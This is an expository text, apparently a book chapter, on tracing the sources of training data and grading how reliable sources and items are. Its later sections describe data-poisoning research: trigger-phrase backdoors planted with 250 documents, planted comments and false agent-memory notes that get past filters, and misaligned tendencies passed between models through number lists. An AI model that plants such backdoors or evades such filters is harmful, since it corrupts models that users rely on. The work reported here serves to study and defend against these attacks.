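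If the training data are available, people can search them directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds. It is this fast because the researchers sorted every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

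Given a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the most unusual combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in a training document, and a user could open the document's original web address and judge the source.

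A match proves that the words were in the training data, which membership inference usually can't do, but the matching document may not be relevant. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Its scores had mostly agreed with a human expert's in an earlier comparison.

Exact matching is also easy to defeat. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15. Each new name broke the match, and the remaining short fragments occurred in many other documents.

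### Supporting documents and causes

Finding a document that supports an answer is different from finding the one that caused it. We can define a document's causal effect by imagining that the developer had left it out:

effect of a document = log P(answer | all the data) − log P(answer | all the data except this document)

A document has a positive effect on an answer if it made the answer more likely. Measuring this effect exactly would require retraining the model once for every document, or 3.2 billion times for OLMo. Influence functions estimate it by comparing the directions in which training on the document and training on the answer would change the model's weights. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues think influence functions require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

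Even a perfect measurement of each document's effect on a model's answer might not identify a source, because well-known facts often have no single source. Suppose 10,000 web pages give the date of the Space Needle. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so each has an effect close to zero, although all 10,000 support it.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They further trained nine open models on these articles and on rewritten versions, then asked the models questions about the articles. A tracing method is given the model's answer, and sometimes the question, and ranks the documents by how likely each is to be the source.

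FakeWiki also includes decoys that keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only recognises the topic will wrongly identify these decoys as sources. The researchers disguised some questions by replacing words, adding role-play or irrelevant text, or asking indirectly.

They compared eleven ordinary search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison of the model's internal activity when it reads the document and the wording of its answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained on examples of answers with their correct sources, including the decoys. The table shows the percentage of the time that a correct document appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

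| Type of question | Best ordinary search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel is clearly the best, even when compared with whichever of its eleven rivals did best for each model and type of question. But on indirect questions, the best method missed the source more than four times out of five, even though it had only a few thousand articles to search and a correct document was always among them. Tracing sources in a real training set would probably be harder, because it has billions of documents and investigators may not have all of them.

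FakeWiki comes closer than most tests to identifying causes, because the models could hardly have learned an invented fact anywhere else. But the training data included both the original article and rewritten versions containing the same fact, and finding any of them counts as a success, so the score can't show which version the model learned the fact from. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim.

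### Teaching a model to name its sources

A developer who plans ahead can build tracing into the model. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset its own tag. They trained the model on every example in two forms, one normal and one with a special marker before the request and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer can then add the marker to any request, and the model will output a dataset's tag after its answer.

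The researchers tried this on two models with eight billion parameters and five datasets, which included medical advice, invented authors and common misconceptions. The models named the right dataset 95.9 and 95.7 per cent of the time, but the five datasets were so different that telling them apart was easy. Finding the training example that shared the longest sequence of words with the answer scored about 94 per cent, and a separate classifier with one billion parameters scored 98.0 and 98.6 per cent.

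DebugLM also held up on harder tests. It beat all the alternatives when the researchers replaced the dataset tags with finer ones, such as a tag for each of 199 invented authors. It still worked when they forced the model to answer with a single letter, while the methods that matched answers to documents collapsed. Mo and colleagues take these results as proof that the model has learned the connection between knowledge and its source.

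A simpler explanation is that DebugLM, which could also see the question, may have recognised which dataset such questions usually belong to. A lone "A" or "B" contains almost no information about where it came from. On questions that combined two sources, the models named both in more than 99 per cent of cases but answered only 30 and 21 per cent of the questions correctly, which also suggests that they may be labelling the subject of the question. The test was also lenient, since each model had ten attempts and wrong tags didn't count against it.

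A better test of cause would be to remove one dataset, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. DebugLM also can't be added to a finished model without further training, and the researchers are unsure whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They acknowledge that someone could deliberately train a model to name false sources, so a model's tag, like a datasheet, is a claim about the source that could be wrong.

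### What crawling, translation and machine writing erase

A web crawler normally records each page's address and the date of its visit, but the address may belong to a site that copied the article from elsewhere. Developers also delete duplicates, and if they keep the copy and delete the original, the remaining address points to the wrong source. Removing menus and advertisements can also remove the author's name or a correction notice. Much of this information can be recovered if the developer or a public archive kept the raw pages. If only the cleaned text remains, a search for matching passages can find other copies, but it can't always show which came first.

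Translation makes a text's source even harder to trace. It changes every word, so the hash no longer matches and a tool like OLMoTrace finds nothing. A search by meaning might still find the original, though FakeWiki's results suggest that such searches become unreliable once the wording changes. The translator may also have introduced an error. It is safest to store the original with the translation and record who or what translated it.

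Text written by models is the hardest to trace, and it makes up almost half of the K2-Horizon collection. A careful developer can record which model wrote each document, what instructions it received and which source texts it used. But that model learned from its own training data, which its makers may never have disclosed. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as a second layer of unknown sources. Even reading every generated document wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model can pass on traits that aren't visible in the text it writes.

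If all these methods fail and nobody can identify the source, its grade under the Admiralty Code is an F.

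## How is a source's track record measured?

The most direct way to measure a website's reliability is to check a sample of its statements, as in the invented example of the pet-care site that got 184 out of 200 right. This can take days for a single site, and a web crawl covers millions. Developers can instead use existing expert ratings, or look at how other people treat a site and how often its claims match those of other sites. They can also ask a language model for a rating.

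### Ratings by experts and editors

The company NewsGuard sells ratings of news websites. Its journalists score each outlet from 0 to 100 by answering nine questions about it. The questions cover topics including transparency, accountability, journalistic standards and the correction of errors, according to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025). That study treated outlets with 30 points or fewer as low-credibility and those above 60 as mainstream. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024) used a set of 85 NewsGuard scores from 2018, in which the BBC had 100 points, CNBC 95, the Daily Mail 15 and the Russian outlet Sputnik 7.5.

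An outlet can earn credit for naming its owners and publishing corrections, so a score of 95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of its statements are true. An outlet that names its owners can still get its facts wrong, and each correction is evidence of an earlier mistake.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent website, rates outlets for factual reporting, with labels such as "mixed" and "very high", and places them on a political scale from extreme left to extreme right. It also rates their credibility as high, medium or low. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) describes the credibility rating as a combination of factual accuracy, bias, and traffic and longevity. Two equally accurate outlets can therefore receive different credibility ratings because one is older or more popular. For a developer who wants to know how often an outlet is right, the factual rating is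 the better measure.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) counted the web domains in each category of the English list on 30 March 2023.

| Category | Meaning | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors normally accept it | 184 |
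| No consensus | Editors disagree, or it depends on the case | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Editors normally avoid it | 178 |
| Deprecated | Editors have agreed on a general ban, with exceptions | 125 |
| Blacklisted | Wikipedia's software blocks new links to it | 569 |

Nearly three-quarters of these domains are in the bottom three categories, but this is weak evidence about the web as a whole, because editors seldom need to debate a source that everyone trusts. The blacklist is also partly a defence against spam, so a site can be on it for aggressive advertising rather than for publishing falsehoods.

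*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) used a list of 11,520 websites that Lin and colleagues had made by combining six sets of expert ratings. The six sets were highly consistent with one another, which is reassuring, but they were not all independent. They included both MBFC and the Iffy index of unreliable sources, and D'Ignazi and colleagues point out that Iffy is based on MBFC, so the agreement between those two is partly due to that overlap.

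Wikipedia's list was not among the six, and it agrees less closely with the others. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that MBFC's credibility ratings agreed only weakly with Wikipedia's list on the 272 domains they shared. Wikipedia's editors list MBFC as generally unreliable.

### Links and deletions

Experts can't rate every site, but their ratings can be extended to unrated sites by looking at who links to whom. Burdisso and colleagues built a map of about 17,000 English-language news sites from 103 million articles. They gave each site known to be reliable a starting mark of 1, each site known to be unreliable a mark of −1, and everyone else 0. One of their two best methods then repeatedly applies this formula until the scores settle:

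score of a site = its own starting mark + γ × the sum, over all sites linking to it, of (share of the linking site's links that go to it × the linking site's score)

Because the factor γ is less than 1, distant sites affect a score less than near neighbours do. Suppose γ is 0.4, a site with a score of 1 directs 10 per cent of its links to an unrated local newspaper, and a site with a score of −1 directs 5 per cent of its links there. The newspaper's score is 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.05), or 0.02, just enough to count as reliable.

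Scoring sites by where they link to worked much less well. This makes sense, since a hoax site can link to the BBC but can't easily get the BBC to link back.

They measured success with macro F1. For unreliable outlets, F1 combines the share of outlets labelled unreliable that really are unreliable with the share of all unreliable outlets that the method finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for reliable outlets, and a perfect method scores 1. The best result was 0.81, on a test with 1,630 reliable and 166 unreliable outlets. The method classified 94 per cent of them correctly, but calling every outlet reliable would have been correct for 91 per cent. F1 for the unreliable outlets, which a developer most wants to find, was only 0.65. The test also left out outlets with a mixed record. When the researchers counted these as unreliable, macro F1 fell to 0.76.

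Burdisso and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores, where 1 would mean that both put the outlets in the same order. However, the method started with the correct labels of the outlets it was tested on. Without these labels, the best single method reached 0.68. PageRank, Google's original measure of how well linked a page is, reached 0.54 with no reliability labels at all, so much of the agreement with NewsGuard may come from popularity.

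A new outlet that nobody links to gets a score of 0, which the researchers say should mean "unknown", but their test counts every score of 0 or below as unreliable. This is the same mistake as reading an F in the Admiralty Code as worse than an E.

Wikipedia's editors remove citations they don't trust, so its edit histories offer a different kind of evidence. D'Ignazi and colleagues collected the histories of articles on five subjects and trained a classifier to predict a source's place on the perennial list from how editors had treated it. Two of the most useful clues were how long a source stayed in an article after it was first cited and who made the final deletion. Sources removed by registered editors were more likely to be unreliable than those removed by anonymous visitors.

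The classifier had a macro F1 of 0.83 on English Wikipedia. It wrongly rated ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, as reliable. The list treats ResearchGate as unreliable because anyone can upload a paper without review, but editors often leave links to it in place, perhaps because it offers free copies of reviewed papers that are otherwise behind a paywall. The classifier may therefore have rated the site as reliable because editors trust the journals that published those papers.

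The test is also slightly circular, because English Wikipedia has had its list since 2018 and editors may delete a source because it is on the list. When the researchers used only edits from before the list existed, the classifier did notably worse, though about as well as it did in other languages. Editors' behaviour is therefore useful evidence even without an official list, but the English result probably overstates how well the method works.

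### Judging claims and sources together

Truth discovery estimates how accurate sources are without using experts. It is based on the idea that accurate sources make true claims, and that claims made by accurate sources are probably true. Because judging the sources and judging the claims depend on each other, the method starts with a rough estimate of each source's accuracy, uses it to judge the claims, uses those judgments to improve the estimate, and repeats.

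TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, begins by giving every website the same trustworthiness. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Confidence in a claim = 1 − the product of (1 − trustworthiness) over all the sites that make it.
2. Trustworthiness of a site = the average confidence in the claims it makes.

The algorithm stops when the sites' trustworthiness scores barely change. The full version also adjusts for claims that support or contradict each other, and includes a damping factor because websites are rarely independent.

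Knowledge-Based Trust, a method Google researchers proposed in 2015, is based on the idea that a trustworthy source contains very few false facts (Dinkov, Koychev and Nakov, 2019, *Detecting Toxicity in News Articles*). Software extracts simple facts from web pages, such as the year a building opened. The system estimates the probability that each fact is true from the accuracy of the sites stating it, then resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of its facts. It also estimates how often the extraction software misreads a page, so that websites aren't blamed for the software's errors.

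In the simplest case, a claim seems equally likely to be true or false. Suppose a source that is right 90 per cent of the time asserts it, and two independent sources that are each right 60 per cent of the time deny it. By Bayes' rule, the first source multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the others divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so together they divide them by 2.25. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of the claim, a probability of 80 per cent. At least six of the less reliable sources would have to deny the claim to make it more likely false than true.

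Mediocre sources can outvote a good one more easily under TruthFinder's basic formula. It gives the claim a confidence of 0.90 and its denial 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, so the good source wins narrowly. A third mediocre source would raise the denial's confidence to 0.94, and the denial would win.

Bayes' rule gives a different result when there are many possible wrong answers. If the sources are naming the year a bridge opened, and there are n equally likely wrong years, the odds in favour of the good source are 4/n to 1. With ten possible wrong years, the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the two mediocre sources. Independent sources rarely give the same wrong year by chance, so their agreement is strong evidence.

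But two sources can easily agree if one copied the other, and the method then fails badly. Suppose four websites answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. A careful site gets all ten right, a careless site gets six right, and the other two copy the careless site's answers. If we assume all four are independent and start each at 80 per cent accuracy, the odds favour the three careless sites' answer by 16 to 1 on each of the four disputed questions. Recalculating the accuracies gives the careful site 62 per cent and the others 97 per cent. Further rounds push these figures towards 60 and 100, the reverse of their true accuracies.

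If we knew about the copying, we would count the three as one source. The careful and careless sites would then tie on the disputed questions, and we would know to look for more evidence.

Copying is hard to detect from the claims alone. Two sites that share true claims may both be accurate, whereas sites that make the same odd mistakes probably have a common origin. In this example, though, the method has marked the shared mistakes as true, so it would not flag them as signs of copying. Evidence from outside the claims is safer, such as identical wording, publication dates or the provenance records described in the previous section.

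### Asking a language model

A language model can rate thousands of websites in an afternoon. In an update to their 2023 study, Yang and Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, mostly released in 2024. They gave the models the web addresses of 7,523 news sources and asked for credibility ratings from 0 to 1. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with ratings by experts.

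When several models vote on an answer, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent sources, because the models learned from much of the same web text and probably share many of its errors.

The models also struggled with obscure sites. Larger models more often declined to rate them, as instructed, while smaller models tended to make mistakes. Five of the nine models confused aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Declining is better because "I don't know this site" can be recorded as an F, while a confident rating of the wrong organisation is misleading.

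Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 outlets' homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified between 85 and 97 per cent of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were less consistent on the outlets NewsGuard considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about a third of these unreliable. On the 916 outlets that MBFC had also rated, the models' agreement with its high and low ratings was often above 90 per cent. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable.

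The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings. They associated reliability with neutral language, transparency and local news, and unreliability with sensational language, conspiracy theories and words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". These explanations are only indirect evidence of how the models reached their ratings, but they suggest tone mattered a lot. If so, a hoax site could improve its rating by using calmer language.

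A further test suggests that the models were often recalling an outlet's reputation. When Loru and colleagues gave them only the web address, without the homepage, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models' ratings may therefore mostly repeat existing ones.

*Decoding AI Judgment*, an earlier version of the same study, reports an experiment with two models and 71 outlets. The researchers told the models to ignore what they already knew and let them open articles and search the web. Even so, Gemini examined specific articles for only 21 per cent of the outlets, and GPT for 33 per cent.

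Both research groups found a political slant. Yang and Menczer report a liberal bias in all nine models, and Loru and colleagues found that models were more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right. Loru and colleagues don't take this as proof that the models have partisan preferences, and suggest that extremist language and misinformation may often occur together in the training data. Both groups measured the slant against experts' ratings, so any slant in those ratings would distort the result. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with experts' ratings and, usefully, with the opinions of people from different political camps.

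Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, had Llama 3.3 check individual articles against Google search results without telling it which outlet had published each article, so that the outlet's reputation would not affect the rating. They then used the results to predict which of five factual ratings Media Bias/Fact Check had given each outlet. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when recent articles were given more weight.

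Eldifrawi and colleagues compared checking articles with an adapted version of a method from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025), which asks models about a whole outlet using fact-checkers' criteria. The adapted version was right 85 per cent of the time. Most of its errors involved 30 new outlets, which they attribute to its reliance on what the model already knew. Checking articles is slower but much closer to measuring a track record.

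### Is one number per source enough?

All of these methods can produce a single number for a source, but reliability can vary widely by subject. Wikipedia's list partly allows for this. For example, it rates HuffPost as fairly reliable for factual reporting on non-political topics. The classifier built by D'Ignazi and colleagues, which learned from how editors treat sources on each subject, gave HuffPost only a 7 per cent chance of being reliable on COVID-19. This figure is a prediction based on deletions, not a count of errors, but it suggests that editors are much warier of the outlet on some subjects than its general reputation implies.

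Sources also change over time. An outlet may dismiss its fact-checkers, or a new owner may buy a respected web address and fill it with junk. Eldifrawi and colleagues therefore weight each article as follows:

weight of an article = 1 / (year of the outlet's newest article − year of this article + 1)

Articles from the newest year have a weight of 1, those from the year before have 1/2, and those from two years before have 1/3. Suppose an outlet published ten articles in 2024, two of them accurate, and ten in 2026, eight of them accurate. Its average accuracy is 50 per cent unweighted and 65 per cent weighted.

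The weighted version raised accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, but the comparison was not quite fair. The unweighted version used the raw numbers of accurate, mixed and misleading articles, while the weighted version converted them to proportions. Some outlets had far more articles than others, so using proportions might have helped even without the weights.

New sources have no record, and a short record can mislead. A site that has passed three checks out of three is not necessarily more reliable than one that has passed 900 out of 1,000. A standard statistical remedy is to start every site with an imaginary record based on similar sites, such as eight checks passed out of ten. The first site then scores 11 out of 13, or 85 per cent, and the second scores 908 out of 1,010, or 90 per cent. A site with no checks would score 80 per cent, so the number of real checks should be stored with the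 score. Otherwise an untested site would look the same as one that earned 80 per cent over many checks.

Many sources also have no rating. In the Bluesky study, only 16 per cent of posts with links pointed to a site that NewsGuard had rated. Many of the other links probably didn't lead to news, but much of a model's training text doesn't come from news sites either.

Coverage is worse outside English. Twelve other language editions of Wikipedia have their own lists, but the English one is by far the most extensive. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that their method's macro F1 fell to about 0.65 in medium-sized language editions. On climate change, it beat random guessing in only 44 per cent of the smallest editions. Training on many languages helped more than training on English alone, but the researchers still had to judge the results by the English list, which may not reflect what editors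 elsewhere consider reliable.

The raters' standards are also disputed. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses MBFC's ratings as one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet, and calls them contested and centred on the English-speaking world. MBFC has described its method as a simple guide, not a tested scientific method. NewsGuard's critics, particularly American conservatives, accuse it of political bias. The company replies that it applies the same published, apolitical criteria to every outlet and asks outlets for comment before criticising them.

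NewsGuard's reply is a good answer to the charge that it treats outlets unequally, but it doesn't settle whether NewsGuard's criteria are right for choosing training data. Transparency about ownership matters to a newspaper's readers, but it has little to do with whether a page gives the right boiling point for ethanol. A developer who uses these ratings should record who made each one, when, and on what criteria, so that the developer can replace a rating without starting again.

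## When does a source grade or an item grade fail on its own?

Even a perfect source rating only describes a source's pages on average. To find pages that are better or worse than that average, a developer has to judge them individually. Researchers have several ways of judging individual items, but most of them measure something other than whether the item is true.

### How to judge a single item

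The quality classifiers that developers use on web text measure how closely a text resembles chosen examples. They usually score likeness to Wikipedia and educational value (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). An encyclopedia entry that gives the wrong date for a battle can score well on both.

Corroboration by other documents comes closest to measuring truth, as long as the grader counts copies as a single source. Even then, authors who worked separately may all make the same mistake. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon without copying any particular page, because they grew up hearing it. And some true claims appear in only one document, so no other document can corroborate them.

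Fact-checking software compares a claim with a reference that its makers already trust. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) lists research studies, encyclopedias, databases of facts and language models among these references. A language model is a risky reference because it may have learned a false claim from the same pages the claim came from.

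Other software separately detects credibility signals, such as bias, persuasion techniques and logical fallacies, and combines them into a score. Srba and colleagues reviewed 175 papers and report that researchers have no agreed list of signals and no standard scale. They also stress that content can lack credibility without being false. For example, a charity appeal can manipulate its readers and still give the correct death toll.

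Writing style may give some evidence of whether a text is true. Grieve and Woodfield compared true and false articles by Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who invented stories, and found that the false ones were written with less confidence and were less dense with information. But they studied only one writer, and a more careful liar might not show the same differences in style.

Some credibility scores also include the website's reputation. A developer who combines such a score with a source grade will count that reputation twice.

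For labels, such as a rater's judgment that a piece of medical advice is safe or dangerous, developers can use confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang. In outline, it works like this:

1. Train a classifier on part of the labelled data and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each label, take all the items that carry it and average the probability that the classifier gave to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
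3. Flag any item if the classifier's probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives items labelled "dangerous" an average 70 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it gives an item labelled "safe" an 85 per cent chance of being dangerous, the method flags that label as probably wrong.

An item grade from a classifier trained on the labels measures how badly each label conflicts with the pattern in the others. It works well when mistakes are scattered. But if nearly all the raters believe that grapes are safe for dogs, the classifier will learn the same mistake and may flag the label from the one rater who got it right.

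Influence estimates, which can help to trace a model's answers, can also grade an item by how far it would push the model towards some chosen behaviour. The simplest version uses the angle between the weight changes that the item and an example of the behaviour would cause:

influence of an item ≈ cos(angle between the two directions)

A result of 1 means the item pushes the model straight towards the behaviour, 0 means it makes no difference, and −1 means it pushes the model directly away. More elaborate versions also account for changes of the same size mattering more in some directions than in others. Value estimates are similar, but the behaviour is a better test score.

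An influence estimate can show that an item matters to a model's answers, but someone still has to check whether the item is accurate. For example, the only web page about an obscure village may have a large influence on what a model says about the village, whether or not the page is right.

### Bad pages from good sources

A source grade works only if the grader knows who the source is. On many web pages, a newspaper or a hobbyist wrote the article and strangers wrote the comments below it. A developer who grades by web address gives the comments the same grade as the article.

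Graf and colleagues estimated how often a stranger's text on someone else's page would end up in training data. Their measure, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page then passes the filters)

They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with test text, then ran the extraction software and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training collection. They posted nothing on real websites. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

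| Stage | Share that passed (per cent) | Pages left, out of 181,857 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4 | 6,183 |
| The test comment survives text extraction | 71.9 | 4,446 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8 | 1,280 |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4 | 517 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1 | 244 |

About 5.5 per cent of the pages that reached the filters passed all three, and 0.13 per cent of the original pages remained at the end. For comparison, Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because 0.13 per cent is a share of crawled pages and 0.067 per cent is a share of the finished collection. If the filters also discard most ordinary pages, as such filters usually do, pages with comments would make up more than 0.13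 per cent of what remains.

The test text hardly affected whether pages passed the filters. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2 per cent of the pages passed, which they didn't consider significantly different from the rate with the test text. This makes sense because the filters score each page as a whole, and a short comment barely changes the score of a long article.

These results come from a simulation with one set of filters. Some sites may block unwanted comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, so the 3.4 per cent figure may be too high. Large companies may also crawl and filter the web differently.

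A high grade for a whole site doesn't rule out tampering with some of its text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training data.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a large amount of good training data prevents a few bad documents from affecting a model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. These documents were intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

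At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In fine-tuning experiments, too, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

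The planted behaviour was gibberish, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless. Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the gibberish would survive the later stages of a realistic training process. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

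Graf and colleagues offer some evidence that later training helps. They planted text that favoured one company or product over a rival in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest model preferred the favoured name in 52.5 per cent of tests when trained on clean data, and in 63.7 per cent when one token in every 100,000 was planted. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap between the two models shrank from 11 percentage points to about 2. The planted text came to roughly 520,000 tokens, similar to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment, though the behaviour was very different.

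Suppose, then, that a website has a million pages and 99.975 per cent of them are clean. That is a far better record than most publishers could claim, and the site still has 250 bad pages. The general formula is simple:

number of bad pages = number of pages × (1 − share that are clean)

A high average doesn't limit the harm a source can do, because a larger site with the same average has more bad pages. The average is also the same whether 250 pages contain unrelated slips or were planted for a common purpose, even though the unrelated slips would mostly pull the model in different directions. The grade describes a page picked at random, so it doesn't account for someone deliberately choosing what to plant.

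An audit probably wouldn't find the problem either. If a grader checked 200 random pages on this site, the chance of missing all 250 bad ones would be 0.99975²⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The grader would need to check about 12,000 pages to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The best remedy is to define the source more narrowly. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before the page reaches the filters, or filtering them separately. Under the Admiralty Code, the article could keep the newspaper's B while the comments got an F. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates, so that developers can look more closely at text strangers have added since the last crawl.

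### Harmful items that look harmless

Item grades sometimes catch what source grades miss, but they can fail on a plausible falsehood because nothing in its wording shows that it is false.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on an AI agent's memory rather than on training data. The memory stores notes from past conversations and other sources for the agent to look up later. Karunanidhi added 360 false notes, about 1.2 per cent of the total, to a standard memory test. The system's content filter had caught 83 per cent of hidden malicious instructions in another test, but it accepted all 360 notes. The agent's accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

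One note gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15, when the real number was 20. The filter could have caught the error only if it already had the correct number. Although this experiment was on a different system, the same limitation applies to any method that reads an item, such as a training document, without checking it against anything else.

Some harmful items aren't false. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied examples planted in fine-tuning data contributed by the public. The planted examples were meant to make the finished model repeat other people's contributions. With 50 of them, one model repeated 8.8 per cent of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4 per cent.

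The researchers then tried several existing methods of detecting planted examples. The best had an F1 score of only 0.378 and missed most of them. Someone grading for accuracy would have found nothing wrong with some of the planted questions and answers.

A filter can do better by looking at many items together. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting malicious influence is a different task from judging quality, and that a small group of planted examples must reinforce one another to have any effect. Their filter, which works on pairs of images and text, therefore searches the whole collection for suspicious patterns of repetition and similarity. In 19 tests, it removed an average of 98.4 per cent of planted examples and 5.4 per cent of clean ones.

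Those figures are impressive, but when planted examples are rare, the second means that the filter removes far more clean pairs than planted ones. If a collection of a million pairs contained 1,000 planted ones, the filter would remove 984 of them along with about 54,000 clean pairs. It also removed clean pairs from collections that had no planted examples, and it sometimes failed against attackers who knew how it worked. The results may not carry over to plain text.

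### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

The strangest failure of item grading is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Their experiment with numbers had five steps:

1. Instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
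4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a second student trained on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

The student often named the teacher's preferred animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a paper on passing traits down a chain of models, reports that Cloud's filter discarded between 23 and 38 per cent of the number data. The preference was therefore passed on despite substantial filtering. Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect with computer code and written reasoning, and with a more worrying trait, a tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

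Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and got broadly the same result. They then tested politicians in place of animals. A Qwen-based student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly.

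They also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful classifier might have found a difference, but a person reading the lists could not have told them apart. Random numbers aren't true or false, so the item grade is a 6, and they contain nothing a safety filter would flag.

Some Qwen students instead became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect on any trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues don't know why Ministral is different, but they think the difference suggests that developers may be able to avoid the problem.

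In these experiments, the student and the teacher started as the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models. One proposed explanation is that making one token more likely in a model also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely. If a number is tied to "owl" in one model, there is no reason to expect the same tie in another.

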